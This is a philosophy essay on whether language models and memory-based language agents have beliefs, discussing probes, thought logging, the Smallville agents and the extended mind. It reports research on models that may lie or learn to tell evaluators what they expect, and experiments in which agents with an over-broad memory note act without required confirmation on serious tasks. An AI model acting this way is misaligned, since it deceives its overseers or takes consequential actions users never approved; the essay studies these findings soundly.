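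Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have stable dispositions to act. Coding agents are perhaps the best evidence that they do. These are language models with tools such as a code editor, and they can divide a task into parts, write a program, test it and try something else if it fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to finish the program and thinks the error is in a certain file. But the user set that goal, and the agent may remember nothing in the next session. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Millière's argument that training produces only shallow tendencies, which depend heavily on the wording of a prompt.

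They suggest two ways to explain why a model's answers change from one conversation to another. One is that each conversation involves a different agent, much as Chalmers thinks. The other is that the model always has the same underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. In that case, inconsistent answers would be evidence of lying, not of a lack of beliefs. Looking inside the model might help us tell. Goldstein and Levinstein add that an inner state may not be a belief if it fails to guide behaviour in a stable way across prompts. They leave open whether models have beliefs.

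### A log of a system's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes a research programme for describing AI systems in terms of beliefs, desires and other attitudes to propositions. He challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would take a full description of the algorithm an AI system runs, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and list the system's attitudes over time. For Schwitzgebel's nursing robot, the log might record that at noon the robot believed the pills were in the drawer, and that a minute later it believed the drawer was empty and wanted to find the pills.

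Chalmers would also like the log to include the system's reasons and, "whenever possible", the mechanism responsible for each attitude. We have only a limited version of such a log for people, and it relies largely on their behaviour.

We could keep a thought log without assuming the inner isomorphism constraint. The logging system could derive many entries from one inner state, just as we can read many propositions off a map. Only the record of mechanisms would show whether each attitude had its own mechanism.

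But anyone building a thought logger must first decide which facts determine what a system believes. Suppose two systems were alike in every surface-level fact but different inside. If surface supervenience is true, a correct logger must list the same beliefs for both, so it must ignore some differences in its input. If the constraint is true, the logger may have to list no beliefs for one of them.

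### The objection that behaviour comes first

Much of this research works by listing the features of a belief and looking for an inner state that has them. Friedman and Duede argue that this method can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. She will reason and act in court as if he were innocent, but she may not lend him her car. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas what we accept also depends on what is at stake.

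A state of mere acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to some degree. Friedman and Duede say that to tell acceptance from belief, we have to watch how the model behaves as the evidence, the stakes and the context change. We would also have to do this if a model's beliefs are in separate fragments, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think ours are, because each context may bring out a different fragment.

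They support this with a comparison to neuroscience, taken from Krakauer and colleagues. Biologists studying weakly electric fish had applied electrical signals to the whole fish and mapped its responses. The biologists realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals came mainly from other fish, while prey produced signals over a small area. When they applied signals to a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

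Someone could accept all this and still think that inner evidence is indispensable. Researchers could vary the stakes and the context while recording a model's activations, and check whether the supposed belief stayed the same. Friedman and Duede wouldn't object, since they agree that inner mechanisms are worth studying and claim only that such work can't be the largest part of the explanation.

The best reply to them is that behaviour doesn't always show what produced it. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that we can't simply apply tests of intelligence designed for people to language models. When a child passes such a test, we have good reason to think her brain works much like an adult's, so we can dismiss the idea that she is just a clever mimic. We have no such background knowledge about a model. One of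 his examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to cues from the people around it.

Clever Hans is an imperfect example, because the psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed him by changing the conditions and watching what he did. Hans usually got the answer wrong when the questioner didn't know it. Friedman and Duede could cite this as a success for their own approach. Blockhead is a better example, since nobody could discover how it works from a conversation short enough for its table to cover.

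Goldstein and Levinstein describe a real network for which evidence from both its behaviour and its inner workings was useful. Nanda and colleagues trained it on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 = 2. At first it got every sum in its training right but did badly on new ones, because it had only memorised the answers. Much later it began to get new sums right too, which was enough to show that it had stopped relying on memory. By looking inside the network, the researchers found that it now turned numbers into positions on a circle and added them there. On a clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

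Block and Williams have a reason to want evidence of this kind, because for them it matters whether a system looks up its answers or works them out. The evidence matters less to someone who accepts surface supervenience, except for predicting what the system will do in untested situations.

### Training a model to say what it believes

Even if a model has beliefs, its developers may not be able to get it to report them honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about trying to do this by rewarding good answers. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most likely to be true.

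In one of their examples, developers train a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. Suppose all the engineer's grades in training are right. An honest system would then do perfectly, and so would an "evaluation simulator", which says whatever the engineer would think. Their answers would differ only later, on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system would say the code was faulty, and the simulator would say it was correct.

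The main theorem is about an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method does not favour some of the systems that perform optimally in training over others, it may produce the simulator instead of an honest system. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if a system can learn to predict mistakes the evaluator makes in training, every sufficiently capable system will be the simulator.

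The main theorem is more limited than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may fail to produce an honest system, not that it must. It doesn't cover methods that favour honest systems for some further reason, such as their simplicity. It also doesn't rule out giving feedback based on a system's inner states, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future research.

The proofs also assume that the system has beliefs. They represent these beliefs as a causal model that contains the same variables as the real environment and gives every possible answer a definite probability. They assume that each question refers unambiguously to one of these variables. So the proofs can't show whether a language model has beliefs or what its beliefs would consist in.

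They don't count against surface supervenience either. The honest system and the simulator give the same answers in training, but they were always disposed to give different answers about the code with the subtle fault. The theorem shows that a limited sample of behaviour can fail to determine a system's dispositions. But surface supervenience is a claim about all of its dispositions, including those nobody has tested.

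### If the search fails

Researchers who fail to find separate states for a model's beliefs may have looked in the wrong way. A probe that measures one direction at one layer will miss anything the model represents in another form or place. Marks and Tegmark found, for example, that probes for more complex sentences, such as "A and B", worked better at later layers.

Suppose, however, that researchers understood a model completely and could show that it had no such states. The constraint would then imply that the model believed nothing, however sensible its answers were. Williams came to find the same verdict implausible for the network twin. A defender of the constraint couldn't make the verdict more plausible by pointing out that the model isn't conscious, because that would be a different reason to deny that the model has beliefs.

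If the model had no inner sentences, Fodor would agree that it had no beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would ask whether it had stored the information in some other kind of representation. Herrmann and Levinstein could still ascribe beliefs to the model if many of those beliefs shared a state that met their four conditions. If nothing in the model met the conditions, they would think it much less helpful to speak of its beliefs, but they don't claim that every account of belief requires an inner representation.

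On Williams's revised account, the model might still have beliefs, provided that it did more than look up its answers. A coarser kind of interpretation would assign those beliefs to the whole system at a given time.

On Schwitzgebel's view, the discovery would not change the model's beliefs*. Pautz wouldn't think it mattered either, but would still want to know whether the model was conscious.

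## A software agent that keeps its beliefs as written sentences

A language agent is a program built around a language model. The program stores its observations, plans and goals as separate sentences in a file. When it has to decide something, it retrieves some of these sentences and passes them to the model, which writes what to do next. You don't have to search for separate inner states in such a program, because you can read any stored sentence, delete it and run the program again, whatever is going on inside the model.

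The best-known language agents are the 25 characters in Smallville, the simulated town in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). The same version of ChatGPT wrote the words and actions of all 25, but each character had its own file. Park and colleagues describe the characters as planning, remembering and inviting one another, but add that this is shorthand and doesn't imply genuine agency.

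### From a sentence to a party

Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, started with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. This is how a sentence in her file leads to action:

1. The program stores the sentence with the date and time.
2. When Isabella has to plan her day or respond to someone, the program gives every sentence in her file a score.
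3. It sends the model the highest-scoring sentences, along with a description of Isabella and her situation.
4. The model writes what she does or says next, such as inviting a customer to the party.
5. The program carries out the action in the town and records it in Isabella's file and in the files of characters who are near enough to see it.

The score is the sum of three numbers, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Before rescaling, recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the sentence, and importance is the model's own rating, from 1 for brushing teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance measures how close the sentence's meaning is to the current situation. Suppose a customer asks Isabella about her plans. "The refrigerator is empty" might get 1 for recency but only 0.1 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.2. The sentence about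 the party might get 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a total of 2.1, so the model is more likely to receive it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the program includes the description of the character in every request, so the description doesn't need a score.

Two or three times a day, the program also asks the model to draw general conclusions from recent records. From several records of Klaus reading and writing, for example, the model concluded that he was dedicated to his research. The program stored this conclusion and noted which records supported it. Stored sentences can therefore lead to new ones, unlike the switches we imagined adding to Blockhead, none of which activated another.

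Isabella invited people to a party and decorated the cafe with help from Maria, who in turn invited Klaus. By the end of the second day, twelve other characters had heard about the party, and five of them had come.

### Deleting or altering a sentence

When Park and colleagues blocked the character Abigail's access to her recorded observations, she denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv. With access restored, she described his enthusiasm for poetry. We would expect this if the records worked as her memory, but the test removed all of them at once.

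*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested how a single note affected much more recent models. An agent first did a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and it wrote a note recording this. The researchers then gave the note to the same model in a new session, with a simulated task where a mistake would be serious. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in under 1 per cent of trials. With a note, it did so in 66 to 81 per cent, depending on the type of task.

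Other stored sentences have much less effect. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save records of past tasks, short summaries of lessons learned, or both. Replacing the detailed records with irrelevant ones usually made the agents much worse at their tasks, but corrupting the summaries usually made little difference. One system that stored only summaries did worse when the researchers removed them, but did about as well as before when they replaced the text with meaningless characters.

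In that system, the stored text affected what the agent did, but its meaning apparently didn't. A belief that the shop shuts at five should make you hurry because of its content, so a string of percentage signs shouldn't work as well. Zhao and colleagues mostly measured how often the agents succeeded, so a change in meaning might have altered some actions without affecting success. They also found that many summaries were vague, and that the models' existing knowledge was often enough without them. A note that the user doesn't want to be asked is specific and settles a choice the agent is about to make, which may be why it had a large effect. Even so, a sentence in the file may go unused, like information that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use.

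### How closely the sentences match the beliefs

The file has much of what Ramsey and colleagues could not find in their network, because a character can gain or lose one record while keeping the others. When asked about the party, Tom said he wasn't sure there was one, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The program had retrieved the record of his plan to talk to her but not the record of hearing about the party. We can also ask which records the model received before it wrote a given action, much as we asked which belief Inspector Clouseau had used.

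The match is not one to one. Several records may have the same content, as when Isabella's party appears in an observation, a plan and a conclusion. More importantly, the model supplies much that isn't in the file. When a user set Isabella's stove on fire, she turned it off, though she presumably had no record that fires are dangerous. Another character, Yuriko, said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*, which the model must have learned in training.

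If this background information is part of a character's beliefs, and the model doesn't store it in separate states, then the character violates the inner isomorphism constraint. Taken literally, the constraint would then imply that Isabella doesn't believe even what her file contains. A defender of the constraint could say that only the sentences in the file are her core beliefs and that the model provides general know-how. That distinction seems arbitrary, because knowing that a stove is on fire would be no use to her without the information that fires are dangerous.

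### Whether the sentences are enough for belief

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that an agent had beliefs, because the constraint is only a necessary condition. A calendar program can store "dentist at three" as a separate sentence that makes an alarm sound at the right time, but few people would say the program believes anything.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that language agents do much more than this. They want to know whether such agents can have lives that go well or badly, which on several theories depends on having desires. For them, the best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory that means that P, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence like "You desire that P". They then go through the main theories of belief and desire:

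| Theory | What it requires | Their verdict on language agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism without experience (Stalnaker, Ruth Barcan Marcus) | Dispositions to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | They have beliefs and desires |
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett) | Behaviour that makes sense as the behaviour of someone with those attitudes | They have them |
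| Dispositionalism with experience (Schwitzgebel) | Dispositions to have certain experiences as well | Borderline, if they aren't conscious |
| Representationalism (Fodor) | States with meanings and causal powers, of which everyday psychology is largely true | They have them |
| Functionalism based on everyday psychology (Lewis) | States with the roles that everyday psychology describes | They have them |
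| Functionalism based on the science of human minds | States with the roles that scientists discover in people | Possibly not |

In discussing representationalism, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude too quickly that these agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis and that "their language of thought is English!" As the calendar shows, a sentence can be stored in a file and have an English meaning without being in the belief box. It must also work with other sentences to produce sensible action, and they rely on Isabella's party to show that the agents' sentences do this. They overstate her success when they say that she met every resident of Smallville, since only half of the other characters heard about the party. But her invitations and decorations would still be hard to explain without mentioning the party she was planning.

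Bradley (2025) replies in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* that the behaviour and architecture of language agents both cast doubt on whether they have such states. The Smallville record gives some support to the doubt about behaviour. Four characters said they were interested in the party but made no plan to go. Mei often ended conversations with her husband by telling him it had been good talking to him as always. Isabella accepted so many of other people's suggestions that she ended up saying she was interested in English literature. People also fail to turn up to parties, and the model that ran the town is now very old, so this is weak evidence about newer agents. But it does suggest that having the right sentences in a file isn't enough to make a character act like someone who believes them.

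In *Representation and Agency*, Shea gives a more general reason to require more than stored sentences. He argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent, and that a theory based on real inner representations has to add this as a requirement. A plain text file can contain both "the party is on Friday" and "the party is on Saturday", so a language agent would meet Shea's requirement only if the program or the model tended to detect and resolve such conflicts.

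The doubt about architecture is clearest if we replace the language model with a look-up table like Block's that gives all the same replies. Isabella's file still has a separate sentence for each stored content, and deleting one still changes what she does, but now only a table processes the sentences. Anyone who thinks Blockhead believes nothing will probably say the same of this agent. If so, what the model does with the sentences matters at least as much as the sentences themselves.

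Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own treatment of fictional characters raises another problem. A novelist might work out what each character would do from a list of the character's beliefs and desires, yet the characters don't believe anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain this by comparing them to marionettes. In their view, a thing has no mental states if the explanation of everything it does involves someone else's mental states about that very behaviour. Egan gives a similar reason for excluding the robot that Martians control.

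In Smallville, the program prompts the model with questions such as whether John should react to seeing his son in the garden. If the model has beliefs about what John would do, and these explain what he does, then John seems to be controlled by the model rather than by beliefs of his own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the model is part of John, since they compare it to his cerebral cortex. But the same model also writes for the other 24 characters, much as a novelist might work from 25 sets of notes. The problem is less serious for a coding agent that isn't playing a character, because the model and its file can be parts of a single agent.

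Pautz would object that an agent without consciousness has no beliefs, however good its file is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if aliens visited us, we could know that they had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. The example shows that we don't usually check for consciousness before we ascribe beliefs, but Pautz could say that we would be assuming that the aliens were conscious.

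### Whether the file is inside the agent

The constraint requires inner states, but a file on a disk may seem more like a diary. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a state's location doesn't matter if it plays the right role. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street, just as someone else would remember it and go. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

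Williams relies on this argument when he suggests that public sentences can play the role of inner ones, and he calls storing and using public language "coupled mental processing". A language agent's sentences could then themselves be its beliefs, without inner copies in the model, as long as they played that whole role.

Otto, however, has many beliefs that aren't in his notebook, including the belief that the notebook is reliable, so the notebook extends a mind that already exists. If a language agent's model has no beliefs of its own, it isn't clear that there is a mind for the file to extend. We can avoid this problem by treating the whole program, including the file, as the agent. The file then counts as inner without Clark and Chalmers's argument, but we still have to decide whether the whole program believes anything.

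### When the file and the actions disagree

Rajiv had heard that Sam was running for mayor, but when someone asked him about the election, he said he hadn't been following it closely. If beliefs are stored representations, he may have believed that Sam was running but failed to retrieve the belief. On a theory like Schwitzgebel's, whether he believed it depends on how he would respond on other occasions. If he mentioned Sam whenever someone phrased the question differently, he would be an in-between case, like a person who can recognise a name but not recall it.

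For a more extreme disagreement, suppose a programmer adds a step that turns every sentence into its opposite before storing it, and another that changes it back before the model receives it. When Klaus accepts an invitation, Isabella's file contains "Klaus is not coming to the party", but she sets out a chair for him and tells Maria he will be there. It would be perverse to say she believes he isn't coming. A follower of Fodor can agree, because the meaning of an inner sentence doesn't depend on how English speakers would read it. The file still has a separate state for each content, but its language of thought differs from English because each sentence has the opposite meaning.

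In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the disagreement arose without any such trick. Some agents received a transcript of the original chore instead of a note. The transcript showed only that a user had waived confirmation for something minor, yet Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 then acted without the necessary check in 10 to 60 per cent of trials on serious tasks. If we go by the text, such an agent has information about one chore and draws a bad conclusion from it, but it acts as though the user never wants to be asked, and no sentence it received means that.

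Notes often made this worse by being too broad themselves. One read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Of 599 notes compared with the users' instructions, 93 per cent were rated broader than what the user had said. But the breadth of a set of notes did not consistently predict how often the agents acted unsafely, so Liang and colleagues concluded that reading the notes isn't enough to find out what an agent will do.
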